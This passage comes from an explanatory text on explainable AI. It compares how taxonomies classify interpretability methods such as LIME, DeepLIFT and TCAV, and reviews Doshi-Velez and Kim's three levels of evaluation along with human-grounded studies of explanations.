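The papers Speith compared classify LIME differently, as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" or as feature importance. Explanation by simplification is another name for a surrogate model, and Speith considers it misleading because it suggests that someone simplified the original model. Surrogate models and feature importance are different categories, but LIME belongs in both because the linear model it fits is a surrogate and that model's coefficients are the feature importances.

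Two surveys classify DeepLIFT and integrated gradients differently. McDermid and colleagues (2021) call DeepLIFT perturbation-based, meaning it works by altering the input, and call integrated gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller (2019) say that integrated gradients uses perturbations and DeepLIFT uses the model's structure.

Speith points out the reversal but doesn't explain it. The likely reason is that both methods run the network on inputs other than the one being explained and also use the network's internals. Authors who have to choose between "alters the input" and "uses the model's internals" could reasonably choose either label for either method.

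Speith found no agreement on how to classify TCAV. Angelov and colleagues (2021) call it a concept model, while Samek and Müller call it a meta-explanation, their term for a method that combines other explanations. That label is also defensible, because the TCAV score combines results from many photographs. Speith would classify TCAV as feature relevance, with features that the user defines, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' classification of it as attribution.

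Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the output, also fit two categories. "The payment would have cleared if the card had been at home" is a local explanation because it concerns one payment. It is also an explanation by example because it describes another payment that the network would have treated differently.

| Method | Labels in different surveys | Runs the model on altered inputs? | Uses the model's internals? | Result |
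|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model; feature importance | yes | no | a linear model whose coefficients score the features |
| DeepLIFT | perturbation-based; uses structure | yes, on a baseline | yes | feature scores |
| Integrated gradients | gradient-based; perturbation-based | yes, on many blends | yes | feature scores |
| TCAV | concept model; meta-explanation | no | yes | a score for a concept |
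| Counterfactual explanation | local explanation; example | usually | sometimes | an altered input |

None of the labels in any row contradict each other once the questions are separate.

### Søgaard's objections to the usual axes

Only six methods appeared in more than one of the taxonomies Søgaard examined, and authors classified four of them inconsistently: LRP, LIME, influence functions and TCAV. These conflicts are more surprising than the ones Speith describes, because they concern the axes on which authors most agree, local versus global and post-hoc versus built-in. Authors disagree about how DeepLIFT works, but they place it consistently on these two axes.

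Six methods is a small sample, and some of the conflicts are mild. Most authors call LIME local, while one survey calls it both local and global. The survey had a reason, since LIME's inventors described how to combine explanations of many inputs into an overview of the whole model. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes average local results to see how a model works globally. Søgaard argues that anyone can do this with any local method, so it is no reason to call LIME global.

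Søgaard has a larger complaint about the line between post-hoc and built-in methods. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier used to find out what information a hidden layer contains, after they have trained the network. Søgaard asks how to classify a probe trained alongside the network during its last pass through the data. He asks the same about TracIn, which estimates the influence of training examples from copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

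Both cases are easier to settle by asking whether anyone changed the model to get the explanation. Saving copies of a network doesn't change it, so TracIn is post-hoc. The probe is post-hoc if training it updates only its own weights, and built-in if training also updates the network's. Kim and colleagues fitted their concept activation vectors to networks that were already trained, although Søgaard describes the method as an example of joint training.

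He also objects that "post-hoc" means "after the prediction" for local methods and "after training" for global ones, and concludes that any taxonomy using both axes is strictly inconsistent. This seems too strong, because a network normally finishes training before it makes the prediction that someone wants explained. A local explanation that follows the prediction therefore also follows the training.

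Attention weights are harder to classify. In many networks, they set how much each part of the input contributes to a computation, and researchers often read them as an explanation. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, argues that "built-in" combines two questions: whether the network is designed to provide explanations, and whether the explanation relies only on the network's own workings. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not designed to provide explanations, but their attention weights are part of their workings. La Rosa therefore calls methods that read these weights "post-hoc intrinsic", although most taxonomies treat "post-hoc" and "intrinsic" as opposites.

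Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, call attention weights intrinsic but group them with backpropagation methods, which they describe as typically post-hoc. The network computes attention on the way to its prediction, not on a backward pass, so they acknowledge that the grouping is for convenience.

Søgaard's criticism of Zhang and colleagues is more persuasive. He says their four types of explanation mix parts of the model with forms of explanation. Rules and examples are forms, while hidden semantics concerns a part of the model, the hidden neurons. In the bank's network, for example, "h₁ is on when the card or the phone is abroad" is a rule, but it also describes what a hidden neuron represents, so it belongs to two types. Classifying the part explained separately from the form of the explanation would remove the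 overlap.

### Forward and backward methods

Søgaard's taxonomy keeps the distinction between local and global methods but changes its meaning. A method is global if any of its steps fits parameters by minimising an objective over the model and a sample of inputs, and local otherwise. He also replaces the distinction between post-hoc and built-in methods with one between backward and forward methods. A backward method passes something back through the model, such as gradients or relevance scores, and all other methods are forward.

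| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | attention weights, LIME, influence functions | gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients |
| Global | probes, TCAV, surrogates fitted to a whole data set | some ways of pruning a network's weights |

Søgaard's definitions are precise enough to check, and several of his classifications don't match them. LIME fits the coefficients of a linear model by minimising its errors, and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example of this kind of fitting. LIME is therefore global by his definition, but he lists it as local.

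He could reply that LIME needs only one input, from which it makes its own altered copies, while a global method needs a representative sample of data. He mentions this difference, but only as typical of global methods. If he made it part of the definition, LIME would be local.

Without that change, a method's classification can depend on how its output is computed. Shapley values are local if a program averages the contributions directly, but global if it gets the same numbers by fitting a linear model, as KernelSHAP can. These two ways of computing Shapley values are a counterexample to Søgaard's claim that no method in one cell can be equivalent to a method in another.

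He also lists influence functions and TCAV as forward methods. Both should be backward under his definition, because Koh and Liang's formula for influence uses the gradients of two losses and TCAV measures sensitivity with a gradient. Moving influence functions would contradict another of his generalisations, that local backward methods always produce attributions, because influence functions identify training examples. He says that other authors classified four methods inconsistently, but he puts only one of the four, LRP, in the cell that his definitions require.

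### Can local explanations be unfaithful?

Søgaard uses his taxonomy to argue that only global methods can be unfaithful, because they fit something to imitate the model and the fit can be poor. Local methods only take quantities directly from the model, so the quantities are always right, though people may misinterpret them.

The zero gradient for the bank's flagged payment was correct in a narrow sense, but an analyst who presents it as the card's contribution to the decision gives the customer a false account of what the network did. Calling this a misinterpretation blames the person reading the gradient rather than the method. That is reasonable for a plain gradient, but less so for DeepLIFT and LRP, because their inventors presented the scores as contributions. Both methods can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

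LIME's equally weighted fit to min(x₁ + x₂, 1) was wrong by 0.125 on every copy, so LIME can be unfaithful. The claim is therefore false if LIME is local, as Søgaard lists it. Classifying LIME as global would remove this counterexample, but "local" would then no longer cover the best-known method for explaining single predictions.

Other authors attribute unfaithfulness to different categories of methods. Speith thinks it mostly affects model-agnostic methods, because they ignore a model's internals. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) extends the criticism to post-hoc methods in general, arguing that they rely on approximations instead of the model's own computation. La Rosa is closer to Søgaard and considers local methods more faithful than global ones for single predictions.

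Each of these views has counterexamples. Shapley values are model-agnostic, yet they accurately measure how the output changes, on average, as features are switched on. Built-in explanations can also be unfaithful, as the trees from Wu and colleagues' regularised networks were for up to 19% of test cases. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) says that researchers took faithfulness for granted first with built-in methods and then with post-hoc ones, and warns them not to repeat the mistake with newer approaches. A method's category can suggest where to look for errors, but researchers still have to test its explanations.

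### How much consistency does a taxonomy need?

Speith is more forgiving than Søgaard. He treats taxonomies as practical tools and compares his view to pluralism in the philosophy of science, which accepts that different purposes can call for different explanations. A psychologist may want to know whether a method produces text or pictures, while an engineer needs to know whether it requires gradients, and one short taxonomy can't serve both well. He also accepts that a method can belong to several categories, as long as authors say so.

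This defence works for most of the conflicts, because a method can fit more than one category. LIME can be both a surrogate model and a source of feature scores, and DeepLIFT can use both a baseline and the network's structure. But the defence doesn't justify categories that leave out existing methods, or definitions that contradict their author's own examples. Unlike Speith, Søgaard also wants to prove things about whole classes of methods, which requires exact boundaries between them.

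### Three proposed remedies

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that keeps the three axes and adds separate dimensions for how a method works, what it produces and its output format. LIME would be classified as a post-hoc, model-agnostic, local method that works by perturbation and produces both a surrogate model and feature scores. This removes the conflict over LIME, but it doesn't settle what counts as perturbation, so two people could still label integrated gradients differently.

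Other papers also tried to unify the field, and each attempt added another taxonomy. *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) merged the terms and concepts of more than 50 surveys into one scheme and illustrated it with more than 50 methods. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* proposed a shared vocabulary for the technical and social sciences.

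Speith's second proposal is a searchable database of methods classified along these dimensions. A person could look up, for example, every method that displays feature relevance as a picture. Sokol and Flach had already designed fact sheets that describe a method along more than 30 dimensions, but no public database of this kind seems to be in general use.

He also proposes a decision tree for choosing a method, which starts with whether people already have a model or are about to build one. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) describes the difficulty that such a tree would have to overcome. People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but explanation software makes them choose a technique, and they may choose one that can't answer their question. For example, a customer who wants to know how to get her payment accepted needs a counterfactual, not a saliency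 map. A decision tree would help her only if its questions were about what she wants to know, rather than whether she prefers a local or a global method.

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach without a fixed tree. They compiled 112 questions that different kinds of users might ask, and proposed that an AI agent choose and combine the explanations. They also built another taxonomy, which covers the data and the training process as well as the model.

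### What later authors adopted

Later authors have used parts of Speith's scheme, but none of these proposals has become standard. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites Speith, as well as Schwalbe and Finzel, for four dimensions: the three axes and the type of explanation. It leaves out Speith's separate dimensions for how a method works and for output format.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that draws partly on Speith, replaces the division between post-hoc and built-in explanations with a scale. One point on the scale covers explanations that reflect a model's weights but take no part in the prediction. The scale is a sensible way to handle cases like attention. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) cites Speith's recommendations but classifies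 what users want to understand, because taxonomies of methods don't cover that.

Other recent taxonomies have the same problems. The 2025 review of clinical systems divides methods into surrogate models and attributions, although LIME is both. Innani and colleagues use the three axes and add five families: backpropagation, perturbation, feature, concept and example. The first two are named for how a method works, and the other three for what its explanations consist of. As a result, they classify LIME as a perturbation method and SHAP, which computes Shapley values, as a feature method, even though KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with different weights.

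Innani and colleagues also describe the three axes as independent, but they aren't, because a model-agnostic method is always post-hoc. They do group DeepLIFT and integrated gradients together under backpropagation, so the two methods don't get opposite labels.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, suggests labelling the steps of a method instead of the method as a whole. The five labels are for steps that interpret the data, read the model's internals, record its outputs, carry out further analysis, or present the result. LIME records the model's outputs on altered inputs, fits a linear model to them as further analysis, and presents the coefficients. The labels also distinguish a rule list that makes its own predictions from a tree fitted to imitate a network. Both may show the user a rule, but the first rule comes from reading the model and the second from analysing the network's behaviour.

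This handles mixed methods better than a single label does, and Zhong still allows the usual labels alongside. But the evidence for it is slight, because Zhong applied the full procedure to only three hand-picked methods from other papers and labeled them alone. Nobody knows whether someone else would have chosen the same labels. He proposes that at least two people independently label methods they haven't seen before and report how often they agree. The same test would show whether people can apply the older taxonomies consistently.

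## What are Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation?

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, the first version of their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of an explanation into three levels by who takes part and what they do. The same explanation can be tested at all three levels. Suppose a model checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, and a heat map marks the parts of each image that affected its output.

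| Level | Who takes part | Task | Test of the heat map | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | real users | their real work | whether radiologists make fewer errors with the map | the map helps with this job |
| Human-grounded | people, often laypeople | a simplified task | whether volunteers can predict the model's output from the map | the map helps people anticipate the model |
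| Functionally-grounded | nobody | a computed proxy | how far the model's score falls without the highlighted pixels | the map does well on the proxy |

The tests get cheaper from top to bottom.

### Real users doing real work

In an application-grounded evaluation, people do their own job with the help of the explanations, and the researcher measures how well they do it. For a system that gives students homework hints, the researcher measures their scores on a later test. In other applications, the measure could be the number of errors caught or new facts discovered. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to find out, as a baseline, how much an explanation from a person would have helped.

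They recommend this level to anyone with a particular application in mind. It requires careful design and time from highly trained people, but a good result is strong evidence because the test measures how well the system serves its purpose.

*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) reports a test of this kind. Radiologists checked X-rays for a collapsed lung, first with only the model's prediction and then with a heat map as well. They detected the condition in 211 of 330 readings (64%) before seeing the map and in 216 (65%) afterwards. They correctly cleared 84% of the healthy cases both times. Maps based on the network's attention accounted for three of the five extra detections, while Grad-CAM maps produced no improvement.

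Five extra detections are weak evidence that the maps help, especially since the radiologists also got a second look at each image. Saliency maps did help radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study, but those radiologists were looking for lung lesions with a different system, so both results may be right. An application-grounded result can be hard to apply elsewhere. Kim and Doshi-Velez's 2017 conference tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes this level as real evaluation, but costly and a poor way to compare different pieces of work.

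A good result also would not show that the map is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), another chest X-ray experiment, distinguishes faithfulness from clinical correctness, which three radiologists rated for each explanation. A map that marks the collapsed part of the lung is clinically correct and could well help a doctor, but the model may still have based its answer on something else, such as a drainage tube from earlier treatment.

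### People doing a simplified task

Human-grounded evaluation also tests explanations with people, but gives them a simpler task. Researchers can recruit more participants because volunteers are easier to find than experts such as radiologists and cost less. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this method for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have very little time. An artificial task lets researchers hold other factors constant.

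The difficulty is deciding what counts as success when there is no real job to do. They suggest three kinds of experiment:

- binary forced choice, in which a person sees two explanations and picks the better one
- forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output
- counterfactual simulation, in which a person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

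To test the heat map, volunteers could look at a series of X-rays and predict whether the model reported a collapsed lung. The researcher would mark their answers against the model's output, not the diagnosis, so a volunteer who predicts that the model will miss a collapsed lung is right if it does. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the result to depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the model was correct.

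If volunteers predict better with the maps than without them, the researcher can claim that the maps help people predict this model's output, but not that they help with diagnosis. A radiologist at work can already see the output and needs to know whether to believe it, so the simplified task may not preserve the essence of the real one, as it is supposed to.

### No people, only a proxy

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal definition of interpretability instead of experiments with people. The researcher doesn't need approval from an ethics committee, and a computer can repeat the test on thousands of images.

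To test the heat map, a program could blank out the 10% of pixels that the map highlights most and run the model again. Suppose the model's score for a collapsed lung falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but only to 0.8 when the program blanks out the same number of random pixels instead. Then the map highlights pixels that the score depends on. This test doesn't measure whether a radiologist would make fewer mistakes after seeing those pixels highlighted.

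In Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, a researcher might improve the accuracy of a type of model already known to be interpretable, or show that a new method produces sparser models than competing methods do. Once the researcher has chosen the proxy, the rest is an optimisation problem, often a hard one.

### The condition on using a proxy

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded tests most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy. In their two examples, a researcher who improves a type of model assumes that such experiments have already shown those models to be interpretable, and a researcher who reports sparser models assumes the same about sparsity.

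Without such experiments, a better score may not matter to the people who use the model. The tutorial gives the example of whether a model with five units will save more patients than one with ten.

They allow two exceptions, for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. For example, it would be hard to justify giving doctors possibly misleading heat maps during emergency treatment. The exception for immature methods is easy to apply too broadly, because almost every method is immature when its inventors first publish it. Under either exception, the validation is still missing, and the researcher knows only how the method did on the proxy.

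Doshi-Velez and Kim's own example of a proxy doesn't clearly meet the condition, which requires an experiment. They cite a position paper and write that people have considered decision trees interpretable in many situations, which is a report of opinion.

Many researchers skip the human experiments. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They found 253 matches, and 128 of these papers had tested explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the total. Some of the others argued that their method was explainable by design and so didn't need such a test.

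The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "user" or "human" before words such as "test", "trial" and "interview", but not before "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". A survey of 300 papers from leading conferences by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues also cite, found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. That is probably closer to the truth for prominent research, but it still means that a large majority of papers had no human evidence. Some of those papers may have used a proxy that other researchers had already validated, which the condition allows, but neither count measures how many did.

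### Tests on the border between levels

In application-grounded evaluation ("real humans, real tasks"), experts can do either their complete job or a simpler or partial version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim include the simpler or partial versions because they take less time and more experts will agree to take part. In the collapsed-lung study, for example, the radiologists judged a single frontal X-ray for a single condition, which is only part of their work.

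Such a test is still closer to the application than one with laypeople, because the participants use their professional knowledge and the researcher counts errors that matter in the clinic. But the partial task may leave out something important, such as time pressure or the patient's history. The researcher then has to show, as in a human-grounded test, that the simplification didn't change the result.

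A test with expert participants is not necessarily application-grounded. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians to rate explanations of diagnoses. The physicians preferred a written report combined with a box drawn around the abnormality, and rated this combination best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Because the survey collected opinions about explanations, it is closer to a forced choice between explanations than to a test of diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses from the AI, across all the types of explanation tested.

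People can rate an explanation as useful even when it doesn't improve their performance. In the collapsed-lung study, the radiologists called the Grad-CAM maps useful in 51% of the cases where the model had correctly found a collapsed lung, but the maps didn't improve their detection.

Laypeople can take part in an application-grounded test if they are the real users. For example, a researcher could give some rejected loan applicants an explanation of the refusal and measure whether they are more likely to succeed the next time than applicants who received none.

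A newer approach uses language models in place of volunteers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, think that simulated users can give fast and cheap feedback while researchers develop a method. Because no person takes part, this is a functionally-grounded test by the 2017 definitions, with the simulated user as the proxy. Researchers would first have to check that the simulated user responds as people do.

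### Matching the claim to the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to choose an evaluation that matches their claims. Researchers who claim to help with a particular application should test the explanations in that application, or at least with people on a closely related task. Those who claim only to have found a better way to optimise a given definition of interpretability should use functionally-grounded measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare a mismatch to claiming that a system is reliable but reporting only its accuracy.

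Doshi-Velez had made a similar point in *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 talk based on joint work with Kim. She argued that asking for interpretability is as vague as asking for "good predictions". Researchers have replaced "good predictions" with specific measures, such as average accuracy on new data, and she wanted them to find specific measures for each purpose that interpretability serves.

The title of the collapsed-lung study states that attention-based maps improve interpretability. The study's ratings support the narrower claim that radiologists found these maps useful more often than Grad-CAM maps (47% of cases versus 39%). The detection rates give little evidence that the maps help radiologists find collapsed lungs.

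The matching rule is weaker than the condition on proxies. A researcher can satisfy the rule by inventing a definition of interpretability, optimising for it and reporting the score, even if no one has checked the definition with people. The researcher's claim would be honest but might be of no practical interest.

### Three links between the levels

The cheaper tests are worth running only if their results bear on real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore list three questions for research:

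- Which proxies are best for which real applications?
- What must a simplified task keep from the real one?
- What do experiments with people reveal about which proxies to compute?

For the heat map, researchers would need to know whether maps that cause a larger fall in the model's score also lead to fewer missed collapsed lungs, and whether maps that help volunteers predict the model's output also help radiologists.

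A proxy may not predict results in real use, even if it correlates with the results of a human-grounded test and those correlate with results in real use. If both correlations are 0.6, the correlation between the proxy and real use could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept human-grounded experiments as validation for a proxy, but a proxy validated only in this way could still fail in an application. Experiments are needed to find out whether proxies and human-grounded tests predict real usefulness.

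### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed looking for these links in data. They imagined a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell records how well that method worked for that task. For example, one cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in US patients under 30.

A program could then search for a few hidden factors that account for the whole matrix:

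performance(task, method) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

where the u values describe the task and the v values describe the method. Recommender systems use the same idea to guess which films someone will like. In the invented example below, each cell gives the increase in correct decisions, in percentage points, and the factor values are in brackets.

| Task | Short decision tree (3, 1) | Scores for every feature (1, 4) | Prototypes (2, 2) |
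|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis at the bedside (3, 1) | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Gene research (1, 3) | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Moderating online posts | 7 | 6 | not tested |

For diagnosis with a short tree, the formula gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 1, or 10. Only the values (2, 1) fit both known results for moderating posts. The formula therefore predicts 2 × 2 + 1 × 2, or 6, for prototypes, which gives an estimate without running that experiment.

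The calculation doesn't show what the factors mean. The first number might reflect time pressure or something else, and other sets of values would reproduce the same matrix. Researchers would have to guess what the factors mean and then test the guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped they could do this with cheaper human-grounded experiments.

Filling in the matrix would be expensive because each cell requires an evaluation in a real application. With twenty tasks and twenty methods, that would be 400 evaluations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building shared collections of real problems, such as clinical cases or disputed loan decisions, linked to experts whom researchers could pay to test their methods.

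### What might the factors be?

Doshi-Velez and Kim offered some guesses. On the task side they listed

- whether the user needs to understand one decision or general patterns
- which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly
- how much time the user has
- how much the user knows about the task.

By these criteria, preventing a medical error at the bedside is similar to spotting an abusive post on social media, because both involve a quick decision about a single case. A scientist studying a large biological dataset, by contrast, wants general patterns and may have days to find them.

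The method side depends on cognitive chunks, Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for the basic units of an explanation. A chunk could be a raw feature, a meaningful group of features such as "neurological disorder", or a prototype. The tutorial compares the strings "LMCI, AIU, PSNI" with "ICML, UAI, NIPS". Both groups contain the same eleven letters, but a machine learning researcher recognises the second as the names of three conferences and so has only three things to remember.

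The method-side factors are

- what kind of chunks the explanation uses
- how many it uses
- whether it builds larger units out of smaller ones, as a hierarchy of rules does
- how the chunks combine, for instance whether more of one always raises the output
- whether it includes uncertainty or chance, and how well people understand this.

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to report such factors for every study, along with the level of evaluation and how the problem was incomplete. For example, a heat map for a radiologist could be described as a local explanation, made of image regions, for an expert with little time. This description makes it easier to judge which other results might apply to the heat map.

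### What the authors changed later

The tutorial renamed the levels function-based, cognition-based and application-based, and ordered them from low cost and validity to high cost and validity. This ordering is a useful summary, but it doesn't reflect how well researchers run each test. Suh and colleagues found several studies with only two or three experts, and a careful experiment with many laypeople might well be better evidence than such a study.

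The tutorial also shortened the list of factors and moved the user's background, now called "audience training", from the task side to the method side. This factor belongs partly to both sides because the number of chunks in an explanation depends on who is reading it. A 2018 book chapter by Doshi-Velez and Kim again set out a taxonomy for evaluation and ended with open questions.

Doshi-Velez later co-wrote *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which suggests also using proxies to pick out promising methods before paying for user studies. It sorts the computed properties of explanations into four main groups: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity, which means being equally good for different groups of people. The properties an explanation needs depend on its use. A loan applicant, for instance, needs a list of changes that would all help, while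 a scientist looking for new ideas can tolerate some false leads but doesn't want to miss anything.

This reverses the order proposed in 2017, in which human experiments were supposed to come first and proxies afterwards. The two orders are compatible if researchers use proxies only to reject unpromising methods and people test the rest. But Subhash and colleagues say that the approach depends on knowing which properties each situation requires, and that knowledge has to come from people too. They prefer "property" to "metric" to avoid confusing a computed score with how well an explanation helps its user.

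Kim has stayed closer to the original condition. In the 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues write that functionally-grounded evaluation is well suited to improving how a "verified" method is computed, such as by making influence functions faster. They also write that measures of the final task, such as whether people debug a model more quickly, "remain critical".

Nobody appears to have built the matrix. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, still described it as a proposal. They suggested asking users what kind of explanation they need and designing the algorithm to provide it, instead of inferring hidden factors from experiments. A chemist might specify that an explanation should be a part of the molecule. Subhash and colleagues wrote that matching methods to tasks "remains a grand challenge".

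The nearest thing to it comes from another paper that Doshi-Velez co-wrote. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers to rate the importance of twelve qualities of an explanation for up to six purposes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the combined averages were:

| Quality | Judging what an AI can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing it |
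|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

The table's columns are purposes and its rows are qualities, so it doesn't include any particular method. Its cells contain opinions about what would help rather than measured results.

The specialists' ratings are relevant to the guess that different applications can have similar needs. The ratings depended significantly on the purpose of the explanation, but not on the application (medical diagnosis, hiring, lending, investment or predicting reoffending). However, each specialist considered only one application, so each application had about seven raters, too few to conclude that the application makes no difference.

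## What do human-grounded tests ask people to do, and what have they found?

In human-grounded tests, people choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or work out what would change it. An explanation can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. For example, a bank's network might flag a payment because the card and phone are in different countries. Volunteers who are told only that the card was abroad will wrongly expect another flag when the card and phone are abroad together. But if the bank asks them what would have cleared the payment, they will correctly say that the card should have been at home. And if they have to choose between this explanation and the full rule, they may well prefer the shorter one.

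### What each task measures

Forced choice measures which explanation people prefer. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it as a quantitative version of a basic face-validity test, which checks whether an explanation looks right. People can prefer an explanation that misdescribes the model, so their preference is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to it.

A researcher can improve the test by using a question that has a right answer. In a user study for *ProDG*, participants saw an image and two explanations, one based on the classes the image activated most strongly and the other on random classes. They had to pick the explanation that matched the image, and on ImageNet they did so significantly more often than chance. This suggests that the explanations contain information about the image, although a random explanation is a weak comparison.

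Forward simulation measures whether people can predict the model's output, and counterfactual simulation measures whether they know what that output depends on. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, argue that both tasks can test an explanation's faithfulness and capture much of its intelligibility at once. An explanation that misdescribes the model should lead to wrong predictions, and so should one that people can't follow. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the explanation was inaccurate or hard to understand.

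### Finding the word that doesn't belong

One widely used human-grounded test predates the term. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested topic models, which sort the words in a large collection of documents into topics and describe each document as a mixture of those topics. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words in new documents, and assumed that the topics would make sense to people.

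In the word-intrusion test, a program takes the five most probable words in a topic and adds an intruder. The intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it doesn't stand out merely because it is rare. Participants see the six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. Most people easily find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The score for a topic is

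model precision = (people who picked the intruder) / (people who answered)

and guessing would give about 0.17.

Eight online workers judged each topic. One topic from the *New York Times* consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic, so the topic scored at most 0.125.

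In a second test, topic intrusion, people see a document's title and opening alongside four topics, and pick the topic that doesn't belong. Three are the document's most probable topics according to the model, and the fourth is an intruder. People agreed with the model about articles on narrow subjects, such as the Lindy Hop, but not about the Wikipedia article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

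Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model usually predicted new documents best, but it did worst in the tests with people. Models that predicted better tended to have topics that made less sense to people.

This result may be partly due to the test itself. The correlated topic model allows for topics that tend to occur together, and Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder from a related topic would be hard to spot.

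Doshi-Velez and Kim count the intrusion test as a form of forward simulation because people must tell the model's real output from a corrupted version. This describes topic intrusion well, since people see an input (the document) and judge what the model did with it. In word intrusion, people see no input and rely on what they already know about words. A good word intrusion score means that a topic is coherent, which matters to someone browsing an archive, but not that anyone can predict what the model will do.

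### How length and new concepts slow readers

Doshi-Velez and Kim had guessed that the number and kind of cognitive chunks in an explanation would affect how well people could use it. They helped Lage, Chen and colleagues test this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). The researchers told participants that a machine learning system had worked out which foods or medicines suited each alien, and gave them rules that depended on conditions such as the weather or the alien's mood. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to use the rules.

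For each question, participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one somebody else made, or decided if changing one condition would affect whether a recommendation was suitable. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 online workers and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't pause for too long.

Adding new concepts to the rules slowed people down by about 20 seconds, while making the rules longer slowed them by about 10. Each new concept added about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines at about one second each. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of concepts, because people needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply.

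People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a recurring condition once and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected them to be faster. This is consistent with the example of the conference names, because machine learning researchers already know those names. When readers first meet a name in the explanation, they also have to look up what it means.

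Questions about a changed condition were the hardest. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a recommendation, and people got more of them wrong. But none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked people to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think this is why the difficulty appeared in response times.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

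The aliens' rules were a complete description of the supposed model, so participants only had to apply them. Explanations of a black box cover only some of its predictions, and people have to work out how it will behave on others. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could do this. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

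In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that people make the edits themselves, but Hase and Bansal found the test easier to run at scale when a program made them.

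Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations, and the average rating of the explanations for incomes on a scale from 1 to 7. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that lead to the opposite prediction.

| Method | Incomes | Reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Rating (incomes) |
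|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 5.0 |
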